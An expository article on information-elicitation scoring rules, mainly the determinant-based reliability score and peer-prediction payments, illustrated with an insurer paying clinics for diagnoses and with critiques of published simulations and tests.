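Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 250 to 8,000 records. They made six reports from each dataset by corrupting it with random labels at six levels, from p = 0 to p = 0.5, and ranked the reports by the plug-in score. The ranking agreed better with the true one as the datasets grew. They describe the measure of agreement in the main text as the Kendall tau distance, which counts pairs in the wrong order, but in the appendix as the share of datasets with all six reports in the right order, which guessing would achieve once in 720 attempts.

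The six reports are easy to rank with exact scores, because each has less than half the score of the one before. They keep 100%, 43%, 17%, 6%, 2% and 0.4% of the honest score. A buyer would find it much harder to rank two datasets with 8% and 9% false labels, and the simulation does not show what sample size that would require.

In another simulation, 70% of the records had label 1 and the other four labels shared the remaining 30%. The score still fell as corruption rose, but it varied more between trials. With these frequencies, an honest report scores only about 1/200 of what it would if all five labels were equally common.

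Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with linearly dependent columns, using 2,000 records, four labels and random replacement. The exact score is then zero for every report, honest or not, but the plug-in score still tended to be lower for more corrupted reports.

An explanation the paper doesn't give is that the determinant is a product of several components of the relationship between reports and observations. With a dependent experiment, at least one component is zero, but chance makes its estimate slightly different from zero in a finite sample. The other components still shrink as corruption rises, and the product shrinks with them. More records would not make this ranking reliable, because the estimate of the zero component is entirely noise at any sample size.

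Random replacement is also a favourable case because it weakens all the components equally. In the earlier example of a disease with healthy, early and late stages, the garbling mixed two groups with the same rate of positive tests. It affected only the part of the relationship that the test could not detect, so no score could have revealed it.

In the simulations that compared bins with the Gaussian kernel, the bins generally did at least as well, except when the reports contained only small errors. The simulations used four labels, numbered 1 to 4, and each observation was the label's number plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. These observations almost reveal the true label, because the noise would have to exceed five standard deviations to move one past the halfway point to the next label. The comparison may therefore not apply to a weak blood test.

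### Four rival scores

Statisticians have many other measures of dependence between two variables, and a scorer could apply any of them to reports and observations. Chen and colleagues compared Γ with four of these measures.

Shannon mutual information, also called KL-divergence in this setting, measures how far the joint table is from the table that independence would produce. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two tables' entries.

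The other three start from a standardised version of the joint table. From each entry, the scorer subtracts the value expected under independence, which is the row total times the column total, and divides the result by the square root of that value. The singular values of the standardised table measure the strength of separate patterns of association, from the strongest to the weakest. With d labels, at most d − 1 of them are above zero. The three scores combine them differently:

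- Chi-squared information is the sum of their squares.
- Maximal correlation is the largest one. It equals the highest correlation anyone can produce by assigning a number to each label and a number to each observation.
- Top-k volume is the product of the k largest.

The clinic has two labels, so it has only one such singular value, which is 0.70 for the honest report and 0.57 for the padded one. The last three scores therefore rank reports in the same order. They can disagree only when there are at least three labels.

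Chen and colleagues computed the four rival scores on the simulated data with five labels and six rules. All four generally fell as corruption rose, but maximal correlation barely changed when label 2 turned into label 1. To see why, suppose the observations are perfect and someone merges the first two labels completely. The fifth label still corresponds exactly to its own observation, so assigning 1 to it and 0 to the others, in both the reports and the observations, gives a correlation of 1, the same as before the merge. A product of all the singular values would be zero, because the reports no longer separate the first two labels.

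When two reports came from different rules, mutual information, chi-squared information and maximal correlation also sometimes gave a higher score to the report with more false labels. Chen and colleagues saw no such reversals for Γ or for top-k volume with k = 4. The exact calculation above shows that Γ does have some, so the scores differ only in degree.

Top-4 volume behaves like Γ because, with five labels, it multiplies all the singular values that can be above zero. In general, the square of the top-(d − 1) volume equals Γ divided by the product of the reported frequencies, times a factor that is the same for every report on the same data. The adjusted score introduced earlier divides Γ by the square of that product, so the squared volume is the geometric mean of Γ and the adjusted score, up to the same factor. Top-(d − 1) volume ranks the truth first, preserves Blackwell dominance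 under the same conditions as Γ, and keeps its ranking under every genuine experiment with linearly independent columns. Chen and colleagues say that scores of this family are generally not experiment-agnostic, but top-(d − 1) volume is an exception.

For experiments with dependent columns, they suggest top-k volume with k equal to the experiment's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. In their simulation this was much more stable than Γ. A scorer who uses the standardised table should set k to one less than the rank, because subtracting the independent table removes one component. The scorer must also estimate the rank from the data, since it never sees P.

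### The test of ranking flips

Chen and colleagues measured how often a change of experiment reverses a score's ranking of two reports. They drew a random experiment with four labels and two random ways of corrupting them. They then generated 100 million records and scored both reports twice, first against the true labels and then against the observations. They counted a reversal if the two comparisons favoured different reports. Over 1,000 trials, Γ kept the same ranking substantially more often than any of the four rival scores.

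With exact tables, Γ would never flip, so any flips in this test come from sampling noise. The same is true of top-k volume if k is 3. The paper doesn't state which k this test used, and a smaller k would explain why top-k volume did worse.

The dataset is also far larger than any insurer's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in samples of ordinary size Γ "could not exhibit a clear advantage in this regard", because every estimator adds its own noise, and that this makes it hard to establish that Γ is better than the alternatives. An insurer with a few thousand patients should therefore choose between these scores based more on which errors matter than on how the scores behave under a change of experiment.

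### The image test

Chen and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They trained a neural network on it with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The network turned each of 10,000 test pictures into a list of eight numbers, which served as the observation. They then corrupted the true labels with the same six rules, for values of p up to 0.4, and computed the plug-in score with the plain inner product as the kernel. They report that the score fell steadily as corruption rose.

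The calculation as described cannot give this result, because a plain inner product always gives a score of zero when there are more labels than numbers per observation. The scorer in effect adds up the lists of numbers for all pictures with the same reported label, which gives ten vectors with eight entries each. These vectors span no ten-dimensional volume, so the determinant is exactly zero for the true labels and for every corrupted version. A computer would return a tiny rounding error instead of zero.

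Chen and colleagues may have used a different kernel, a longer list of numbers, or a small correction that keeps the determinant above zero. They list linear, Gaussian and dot-product kernels on their conference poster but do not say which one produced the image results. A Gaussian kernel would have avoided the problem, so the finding may well be right. Until someone reproduces it, however, it is weak evidence that the score works on image features.

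### The employment test

The only test on real reports uses the US payroll survey, the Current Employment Statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate of each month's employment, revises it a month later, and revises it again when it adjusts the series to later benchmarks. Chen and colleagues treated these versions as three reports on the same truth. Their observations were monthly changes in the income and employment taxes that employers withhold and pay to the Treasury.

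The data cover the 209 months from October 2005 to February 2023. The authors sorted the monthly changes in each series into four equally large bins, from the lowest quarter to the highest, and computed the plug-in score:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| First release | 3.5 million |
| One-month revision | 24.9 million |
| Final value | 33.9 million |

Chen and colleagues conclude that revisions substantially improve reliability. An economist would expect this order, but they warn that statisticians may have adjusted the employment figures indirectly using tax withholding records. The final series could then match the tax records because it is partly based on them, which would violate conditional independence. Chen and colleagues therefore call the scores indicative rather than definitive.

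### The noise floor

More basically, the scores may contain no signal. The plug-in score is a squared volume, so it is positive even when reports and observations are unrelated. Its average for unrelated data is the noise floor, and a score means little unless it is well above that floor. The paper gives no noise floor for the employment test. The estimate that follows is independent of the paper.

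The first step is to find the scale of the scores. Γ is at most one by definition, so scores in the millions must come from a table of counts that were not divided by N. The 209 months give 208 changes, or 52 in each of the four bins. When every row and column of a four-by-four table of whole numbers sums to 52, the determinant is always a multiple of 208. The square roots of the three published scores are 1,872, 4,992 and 5,824, which are 208 times 9, 24 and 28. This leaves little doubt that the scores are squared determinants of raw counts.

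The second step is to work out what unrelated series with the same bins would score on average. Suppose that someone shuffles the reports at random among the months, which destroys any relationship but keeps the bin sizes. If there are as many observation values as labels, the average squared determinant of the counts is

(product of the report counts) × (product of the observation counts) / C(N − 1, d − 1),

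where C(N − 1, d − 1) is the number of ways to choose d − 1 items out of N − 1. Four patients are enough to check the formula. If two are reported sick and two test positive, a third of all shuffles match the reports and tests perfectly or reverse them perfectly, which gives a squared determinant of 16. The other shuffles give zero. The average is 16/3, and the formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 / 3, which is the same.

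For the employment data, the formula gives

52⁸ / C(207, 3) = 53.46 trillion / 1,456,935 ≈ 36.7 million.

All three published scores are below this average. A few extremely high scores raise the average above a typical shuffle's score, so it also helps to know how often a shuffle scores higher than each version. If the entries of the standardised table vary roughly like normal noise, about 58% of unrelated pairs of series would score higher than the first release, 26% higher than the one-month revision and 22% higher than the final value. None of the versions can be distinguished from noise by the usual standards, and their ranking may be due to chance.

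A fair noise floor is probably even higher, because two series that share only a seasonal pattern would still tend to score higher than fully shuffled data. The employment series is not seasonally adjusted, and tax payments are likely to be seasonal too.

Employment and tax payments may still be related. With four bins, the determinant multiplies three singular values, so one or two values near zero make it small even when another is large. Taxes might clearly separate months of large gains from months of large losses but not separate the two middle bins. With two bins per series, there would be only one singular value, and a moderately strong relationship would be detectable in 208 months of data.

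The noise floor falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records raised to the power d − 1. In the simulations with five labels, 16 times as many records lower it by a factor of about 65,000. The noise floor may also explain why the small simulated datasets were hard to rank. The random experiments were weak, with an average det(PᵀP) of about 1.6 millionths, compared with one for perfect observations. By a rough calculation, the noise floor at 250 records is about as high as the exact score of a report in which random labels have replaced half of the true ones.

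### A checking procedure

Before relying on a score, a scorer can first shuffle the reports about a thousand times, leaving the observations in place, and compute the score each time. This gives the noise floor and the share of shuffles that score higher than the real report, and it works for any kernel or number of observation values. If the records are monthly, the scorer should shuffle whole years to preserve the seasonal pattern. The clinic with 1,000 patients passes easily, with an estimated score of 0.0182 against a noise floor of 0.00006.

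Each report needs its own noise floor, because the floor depends on the reported frequencies. The earlier example of 100 patients and a weak test shows why. There the plug-in estimator gave a higher expected score to a report with 40 false cases than to the honest one (figures in millionths):

| Report | Expected plug-in score | Noise floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 305 | 220 | 1.39 |
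| 40 false cases | 628 | 611 | 1.03 |

Almost all of the false report's score is noise, and the ratio ranks the two reports correctly. When there are as many observation values as labels, this ratio is the squared top-(d − 1) volume times a factor that depends only on N and d, so it is also a sound way to rank large datasets. But both ratios are close to one, so neither score is reliable for a buyer with a single dataset of this size.

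Next, the scorer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing N records from the dataset with replacement and computing the score. To compare two reports on the same patients, it should draw the same patients for both and look at the difference between the scores, which cancels much of the noise. Resampling draws some records more than once, and these duplicates always match each other, which inflates the plug-in score further. If the table is square, the scorer can avoid this by resampling the determinant before squaring it.

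The scorer should also check how often each label is reported. Chen and colleagues warn that when one label dominates the reports, the rare labels may have too few records to show how their observations differ. A label with five records contributes a column that is mostly noise, and this noise affects the whole score because the determinant multiplies entries from every column. The scorer can collect more records or merge the rare label with a similar one, as long as it does the same for every report it compares.

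The singular values of the standardised table show where a low score comes from. Shuffling gives the range that noise alone produces for each value. If the smallest unshuffled value falls within its range, the data do not support a score for all the labels. The scorer then needs fewer labels, a richer observation or a top-k volume that leaves out the weak components. A weak component, like a low score, can come from either the reports or the observations. If several independent sources produce the same weak component, the observation is the more likely cause.

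Finally, the scorer has to check whether the source saw the observations before reporting. A clinic that copies its diagnoses from the blood tests would pass every check above, because copying strengthens the relationship that these checks measure. Ruling this out requires evidence from outside the data, such as a laboratory log showing that the clinic submitted its reports before the results were available. For the employment figures, the scorer would need to find out whether any of the revisions used tax records.

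## Paying by the score: when truth is the best report

An insurer can turn the score into a payment by multiplying it by a fixed amount of money, B. Chen and colleagues prove that the truth has the highest expected score, so it also has the highest expected payment, though a relabelling pays exactly as much. The clinic therefore can't do better than to report honestly if it cares only about its expected payment, already holds the diagnoses and hasn't seen the blood tests.

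Within these limits, the incentive to report truthfully holds even if the clinic doesn't know how accurate the test is or disagrees with the insurer about it. Even if the clinic studies all 1,000 diagnoses before planning its report, it can't find a lie that pays more on average than the truth.

However, the insurer has to base payments on the right estimate. For the clinic with 100 patients and a weak test, the plug-in estimate pays twice as much on average for the report with 40 false cases as for the honest one. Aznag and colleagues consider an unbiased estimate crucial because it extends a guarantee about the exact table to payments based on a sample. Their formula for two labels gives the honest report 77 millionths on average and the false one 23. An insurer facing one clinic also needs a weaker condition than they usually require. The underlying measure must not rise when someone garbles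 the reports, but the effect of garbling the observations doesn't matter, because the clinic cannot alter them.

Paying by a score can take much less data than measuring reliability. One draw of the stratified-matching estimator uses four patients, which is far too few to judge a clinic but enough that a truthful report earns the most on average. *Elicitability* (2025) finds something similar for an analyst with a conflict of interest and data that nobody can verify. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, four observations are enough to reward honest reporting of the average coefficients and their variances and covariances, however many variables the model has.

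### Observations seen in advance

A clinic that sees the blood tests first can copy them, reporting every positive patient as sick and every negative patient as healthy. This makes 150 labels false: 100 sick patients who tested negative and 50 healthy ones who tested positive. The expected table becomes:

| | Reported sick | Reported healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 0.45 | 0 |
| Test negative | 0 | 0.55 |

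The area is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 and the score is 0.0613, twice the truthful 0.0306. No report can score higher on this test, because the area always equals 0.2475 times the difference between the share of positive patients and the share of negative patients whom the clinic reports as sick, which is at most one. The clinic gets the maximum score without examining anybody. Dividing by the reported frequencies doesn't help, since the adjusted score rises from 0.49 to 1.

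Even a partial leak makes lying profitable. If the clinic sees a random tenth of the results, copies those and reports truthfully on everyone else, its expected score rises by about 8%.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest collecting the reports first. Forecasting competitions follow the same order. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use a model in which everyone submits all their forecasts before the first event. An insurer could store blood samples and analyse them once the clinic has committed to its diagnoses. It could also save money by analysing only a random selection of them and keeping the selection secret until then.

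The insurer has to keep individual results secret, but it can safely publish the test's general accuracy, the rates of 80% and 10%, since the truth scores highest whatever they are. It should be more careful with an itemised payment that shows how each patient tested. If the same patients return next year and the test tends to err on the same people, last year's results will help the clinic predict this year's errors.

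Blinding also fails if the clinic can buy the same test. Some of the test's errors are random, but others come from something in the patient's blood and will recur. A clinic that runs the test itself can predict the recurring errors and copy them in its report. The insurer can make this harder by choosing among several different tests after the reports arrive.

### A clinic that gains from false diagnoses

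Most sources care about more than the score. Suppose the balanced clinic, with 500 sick patients and 500 healthy ones, earns an extra $10 for each healthy patient it reports as sick. If it upcodes a share t of its healthy patients, its score falls to (1 − t)² of the honest value and its billing rises by $5,000 × t. Its total expected payoff is

B × 0.0306 × (1 − t)² + $5,000 × t.

This is a convex function of t, a curve that sags in the middle, so its highest point is always at one end. The clinic either reports truthfully or calls everyone sick. Calling everyone sick scores zero and earns $5,000, so the truth pays at least as well only if B × 0.0306 is at least $5,000. That requires a B of about $163,000. At that level the payoffs are:

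| Healthy patients upcoded | Expected score payment | Extra billing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 100 | $3,200 | $1,000 | $4,200 |
| 250 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $3,750 |
| 400 | $200 | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| 500 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The first false case costs the clinic about $20 in score payments, and the last costs almost nothing. A clinic that has already upcoded more than half of its healthy patients therefore gains by upcoding more of them.

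*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) states the general requirement that honest reporting must pay more than lying, by enough to offset any outside gain from lying. The insurer knows the $10 because it sets its own prices. To find B, however, it also needs to know how high an honest report will score, which depends on det(PᵀP), so a payment that must outweigh an outside gain is no longer detail-free.

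A lower bound on det(PᵀP) is enough, but a cautious bound makes the insurer pay more. If the insurer is sure only that the two positive rates differ by at least 50 percentage points, it must set B at $320,000. Since the actual difference is 70 points, it then pays an honest clinic $9,800 instead of $5,000. If the bound is wrong and the rates differ by only 30 points, an honest report earns only $1,800, so the clinic calls everyone sick.

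The insurer could recover some of the cost by deducting a fixed $5,000 from its other payments to the clinic. This wouldn't weaken the incentive, because the clinic's choice depends only on the differences between payments, but the clinic must be unable to leave the arrangement. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are comparatively small, or whom they can require to answer.

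A source may also have stakes that the payer cannot see. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies a manager who forecasts demand and privately gains or loses if the firm expands. If the firm knows the manager's stake, it can offset that stake through pay. But suppose that two different stakes are possible at every forecast and the firm asks only for the forecast. Cowgill proves that exact honesty is then possible only if the forecast does not influence the decision.

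The proof compares two managers who have the same forecast but different stakes. They face the same payments, so if both are honest, a change in the forecast changes their expected payoffs by the same amount, and the gap between those payoffs stays constant. That gap equals the difference in their stakes times the probability of expansion, so this probability must be the same at every forecast. The firm can avoid this restriction by asking managers to report their stakes too, though it may then have to pay them more or give up some profitable expansions.

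The clinic's insurer is in a better position because diagnoses are discrete. A manager can shade a forecast from 70% to 70.1% while losing almost no accuracy, but a false report of diagnoses must misreport at least one whole patient. The insurer can therefore set B knowing only an upper limit on the gain per false case, provided it can rule out relabelling.

In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) design payments for a survey on a sensitive matter such as HIV status, where respondents lose some privacy by answering. Setting the payments requires knowing how common each answer is and roughly how much respondents might value that privacy. If that value has no upper limit, no finite payment will persuade everyone to take part and tell the truth.

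### Swapped labels

A complete relabelling earns the same score as the truth, so even a small outside gain can give a clinic reason to misreport. The balanced clinic gains nothing by swapping "sick" and "healthy", because it would still bill for 500 sick patients. But if a clinic with 100 sick patients among 1,000 swapped the labels, it would bill for 900 instead of 100 and gain $8,000, with the same expected score payment. Raising B cannot prevent this, because it would increase the expected payment for both reports equally.

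With two labels, an insurer that knows that sick people test positive more often than healthy people can rule out the swap by paying according to the estimated determinant before squaring:

B′ × (ad − bc) / N²,

where a and c are the numbers of positive and negative tests among the reported sick, b and d are the same numbers among the reported healthy, and B′ is again a fixed amount of money. This estimate is correct on average for any number of patients. Swapping the labels reverses its sign, so the clinic that swaps has to pay the insurer.

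This payment also removes the all-or-nothing choice, because each false case lowers the expected payment by the same amount. For the balanced clinic, a B′ just above $28,571 makes each false case cost slightly more than the $10 it earns. For the clinic with 100 sick patients, B′ must exceed $142,857. At that level, an honest report earns $9,000, the same amount the clinic could gain by calling everyone sick. If the clinic swaps the labels, it pays the insurer $9,000 instead of receiving $9,000, so it loses $18,000 to gain $8,000 in billing.

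With three or more labels, the sign of the determinant is not enough to detect every relabelling, because rotating three label names leaves it unchanged. The insurer then needs to know something about each label, for example that some test result is more common under it than under any other label. Alternatively, it could pay for a thorough examination of one patient from each reported group. This would expose any relabelling, because every patient in a relabelled group has a true label different from the reported one.

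### When good data cost money

So far the clinic has held its diagnoses before it considers what to report. If it first has to examine its patients, the payment must also make careful examination worthwhile. Suppose a quick look costs nothing and gets 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy right, while a careful examination gets everyone right and costs $5 per patient. With B at $163,000 the balanced clinic faces this choice:

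| | Expected payment | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful examination | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Quick look | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |

The clinic takes the quick look and honestly reports what it saw. Its score is positive either way, but the $3,200 increase in payment for being careful would cover the cost only if a careful examination cost less than $3.20 per patient.

The insurer could raise B to about $255,000, which pays $7,812 for careful data and $2,812 for a quick look. The extra $5,000 just covers the cost of careful work, so the clinic keeps $2,812 either way. Examining only half of the patients carefully would leave it with less than either extreme, because the payment is convex in effort too. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), a payer who knows the maximum possible cost of effort can scale payments to induce it. The insurer would also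 have to know how well the test separates the sick from the healthy.

Squaring the determinant saves money here because it concentrates the payment on the best data. The unsquared payment would have to give $12,500 for careful data to create the same $5,000 difference. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) shows that the cheapest scheme has an expected payment that covers the reporter's cost of effort if the reports are at least as informative as the payer wants, and is zero otherwise. The clinic would receive $5,000 for careful data and nothing for less informative data. But no scheme based on a fixed number of records can pay this on average, because its expected payment is a polynomial, which cannot jump from zero to $5,000. The paper therefore approximates the jump with a polynomial that garbling cannot raise.

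Truthfulness alone is a weak requirement for a payment rule. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) points out that a constant payment meets it trivially. A clinic paid a flat fee has no reason to lie, but it can also collect the fee without examining anyone.

A clinic that chooses which patients to include can also raise its payment without lying. If the clinic with 100 sick patients leaves out 800 of the healthy ones, its data become balanced, and an honest report scores nearly eight times as much. The theorem compares reports on a fixed list of records, so the insurer must set the list before the clinic reports.

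### Bonuses and prizes

Payers often prefer a bonus for scores above a threshold to a payment proportional to the score. With such a bonus, an honest report can have the highest average score and still be less likely to earn the bonus than a false one. Suppose the earlier clinic, with 100 patients and a weak test, gets a bonus if the unbiased score exceeds 900 millionths. By direct calculation, the honest report earns the bonus about 5% of the time, while the report with 40 false cases earns it about 13% of the time despite its lower average score. The false cases make the estimate noisier, which helps when only unusually high scores earn the bonus.

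Low thresholds cause a different problem. If the insurer penalises negative scores, a clinic can avoid all risk by calling everyone sick, which always scores exactly zero. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, use this argument to show that determinant mutual information does not make honest reporting the best choice under every increasing payment rule. A threshold that an honest clinic passes easily also allows some cheating. If the large balanced clinic gets $5,000 for a score above 0.025, it passes 99.9% of the time when honest. At $10 per false case, it earns most by upcoding about a dozen patients.

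Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance: a truthful report must be at least as likely as any lie to reach any given score. This property holds exactly when the truth is the best report for everyone whose benefit rises with the score, whether they are cautious, like risk or care only about a bonus. Zhang and colleagues found no existing peer-prediction scheme with this property under general conditions.

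A lottery can give any truthful scheme with bounded scores this property. The payer rescales the score to between zero and one and uses the result as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Since there are only two outcomes, everybody prefers a higher chance of winning, and the truth gives the highest chance because it has the highest average score. For the balanced clinic, the unbiased score lies between about −0.00006 and 0.0626. An honest report wins 49% of the time, the padded report wins 31% of the time, and a report that calls everyone sick almost never wins. A prize of about $10,200 creates the same incentive as the proportional payment of $5,000.

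The drawback is noise. The proportional payment varies by about $320 around its average, whereas the lottery pays either everything or nothing. Zhang and colleagues measure this loss by a scheme's sensitivity, which is how fast the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. To recover some of it, they divide the questions into separate groups, hold a lottery for each group and pay the average. For the clinic, one can compare the schemes by how far honest reporting is ahead of calling everyone sick:

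| Payment on 1,000 patients | Honest lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the score | 15.6 |
| One lottery on the whole score | 1.0 |
| 250 lotteries, each on four patients | 3.9 |

When there are only two labels, Zhang and colleagues also propose a scheme without lotteries, called enforced agreement. The payer decides in advance how many reports of each label it will count. If the source uses one label too often, the payer picks the excess reports at random and changes them to the other label. It then pays for each report in the corrected set that matches another person's report.

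The insurer could use blood tests in place of the other person, counting a match when a "sick" report comes with a positive test or a "healthy" report with a negative one. With a target of 500 reports of each label, the honest balanced clinic gets 850 matches on average. If the clinic calls everyone sick, the insurer changes 500 random reports to "healthy" and the average falls to 500. Any lie replaces some reports with an equal number that are less likely to match, so it lowers the chance of reaching any given threshold. The insurer only has to know that sick people test positive more often than healthy people, which also rules out the swap.

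In simulations with two labels, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the stochastically dominant schemes, except when the labels were almost equally common. Zhang and colleagues also modelled 50 workers who each label 50 items, choose how much effort to make, and earn a bonus if they score above a threshold. Enforced agreement needed the lowest total payment to sustain a given effort, less than any truthful scheme with proportional payments, and its advantage grew with the effort required. But with three labels, it is stochastically dominant only if the two people's answers are related in a very special way.

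Rankings are easier to handle than large sets of unordered labels. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pays people for each pair of items they rank in the same order as a peer. If the peer is more likely to agree than disagree with each honest comparison, whatever else the person knows, truthful reporting is stochastically dominant for any number of items. The paper proves this for several standard models of noisy rankings, in which the items are interchangeable before anyone evaluates them.

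A prize for the top source changes the incentives again, because each source then cares only about beating its rivals. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the same forecaster reports more than 90% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games described a similar strategy of modelling the other entries and searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

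Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for every forecaster. Their solution is another lottery. All participants start with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. If two balanced clinics have rescaled scores of 0.49 and 0.31, the honest one has a 59% chance of the prize and the padded one 41%. Each clinic's chance rises linearly with its own score, and it cannot influence the rest of the formula, so the truth stays the best report, but the worse dataset often wins.

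Stochastic dominance does not generally make honesty the best strategy in such contests. Zhang and colleagues explain that people who answer the same questions have correlated scores, and a lie that lowers someone's score may still improve their chance of finishing first by changing the correlation. Clinics with separate patients and blood tests avoid this problem because their scores are independent. A clinic's chance of beating its rivals then depends only on how likely it is to reach each possible score, so a stochastically dominant report maximises that chance.

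## When the observation is another party's report

Suppose the insurer has no blood test but can pay a second clinic to diagnose the same patients. It can then compare the two clinics' reports much as it compared one clinic's reports with the test results. But the second clinic may also report whatever pays best, so honesty (reporting one's own diagnosis, right or wrong) may be the best choice for one clinic only if the other is honest too.

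Take 1,000 patients, half of them sick. Each clinic diagnoses 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy correctly, and the clinics' errors are independent. If both are honest, the expected counts are:

| | Clinic B: sick | Clinic B: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A: sick | 410 | 90 |
| Clinic A: healthy | 90 | 410 |

### Truth as an equilibrium

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the first peer-prediction scheme, in which honesty by everyone is an equilibrium. The payer has to know the table above in advance. When clinic A reports "sick", the payer forecasts an 82% chance that B will report "sick", and when A reports "healthy", the forecast is 18%. The payer then scores the forecast against B's actual report, using a proper scoring rule. If B is honest, 82% is what A should believe after finding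 a patient sick, so A does best by reporting "sick".

Suppose the payment per patient is $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A clinic that finds a patient sick expects $0.85 for reporting "sick" and $0.44 for reporting "healthy". But if both clinics report every patient as sick, the forecast is always 82%, which is nearly right, so each clinic earns $0.97 per patient without examining anyone. This is also an equilibrium, because a clinic that reported "healthy" while the other reported "sick" would earn only $0.33.

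A better scoring rule cannot remove this problem when there are only two clinics and one patient. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that any scheme that asks only for one of two possible answers and makes truth-telling an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff. For larger groups, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes combining a specially chosen scoring rule with a punishment when everyone gives the same answer.

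People do find these equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2014 experiment in which paid online workers played a simple version over many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Workers who had no incentive to tell the truth were more truthful than those in the peer-prediction scheme. Another 2014 experiment did not find the problem, but *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* points out that this experiment offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on one.

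### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several patients to make constant answers worthless. In the simplest version of their scheme, the payer gives each clinic $1 if the two agree on a patient. It then compares A's report on a second patient with B's report on a third and deducts $1 if they agree, because agreement between reports on different patients can only be chance.

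Honest clinics agree on the same patient 82% of the time and on different patients 50% of the time, so each expects to earn $0.32. Clinics that call everyone sick always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. Clinics that toss coins also earn nothing on average, whatever the coin's bias. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more.

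They also show that careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is some chance, however small, that one of the reporters on each task is certain to be honest and is right more than half the time. This holds even if the payer doesn't know which reporter that is. The earlier sections did not have to deal with uninformative equilibria because a blood test, which is always present, serves as this kind of reporter.

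The payer no longer needs to know the whole table, only that there are two possible answers and that honest answers are positively correlated. The second condition matters because if clinic B swaps "sick" and "healthy", an honest clinic A loses $0.32 per patient and would do better to swap its labels too.

### Which answers go together

The scheme can fail with three or more answers, because some pairs of different answers also tend to occur together. Suppose two annotators label 900 pictures, a third of them each of cats, dogs and foxes, and often disagree about which of the last two they are looking at:

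| | Second: cat | Second: dog | Second: fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: cat | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| First: dog | 30 | 150 | 120 |
| First: fox | 30 | 120 | 150 |

If the annotators answered independently, each cell would hold 100 pictures. Honest annotators agree on 60% of the pictures, against 33% by chance, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them about $0.27 per picture. If both call every fox a dog, they agree on 87%, against 56% by chance, and earn $0.31. Merging the two labels raises their pay because when one honest annotator answers "dog", the other is more likely than usual to answer "fox".

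*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that this is common in practice, using 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The original scheme needs every pair of different answers to be negatively correlated. Neighbouring grades tend to occur together, so that condition held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

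The paper's solution is a scheme called Correlated Agreement. Let Δ(i, j) be the share of tasks on which one honest reporter answers i and the other answers j, minus the share expected by chance. The payer counts i and j as a match if Δ(i, j) is positive, even if they differ, and again deducts the matches between reports on different tasks. The expected payment is the sum of Δ over all pairs of honest answers whose reports count as a match. Honest reporting counts exactly the pairs with positive Δ, so no strategy has a higher expected payment. If one reporter ignores the truth, the expected payment is zero, because every row and column of Δ sums to zero.

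In the example, "dog" and "fox" now count as a match, and honest annotators earn $0.31. They would earn the same by calling every fox a dog, so the scheme doesn't reward the effort of telling the two apart. No other fixed table of scores for pairs of answers would do better here. To pay more for honesty than for merging the labels in either direction, a table would have to give dog–fox pairs more on average than dog–dog and fox–fox pairs. But then one annotator could gain by swapping the two names.

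A payer who doesn't know the signs of Δ can learn them from the reports. The payer splits the tasks into two halves and uses each half's reports to decide what counts as a match in the other. Reporters might try to influence the signs the payer learns, but this can't earn them more than honest reports scored with the correct signs. With finitely many tasks the payer may get some signs wrong, so the guarantee is only approximate. The number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and the inverse square of the error allowed.

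### Paying for dependence

The payment for honest reports under Correlated Agreement is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Δ. This quantity measures how strongly the two reporters' answers depend on each other. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* generalizes this to mechanisms that pay each person a measure of the dependence between their reports and a peer's. The measure must never rise when someone garbles their answers. A dishonest strategy that treats each task separately is a garbling, so it cannot raise the expected payment, whatever the peer does.

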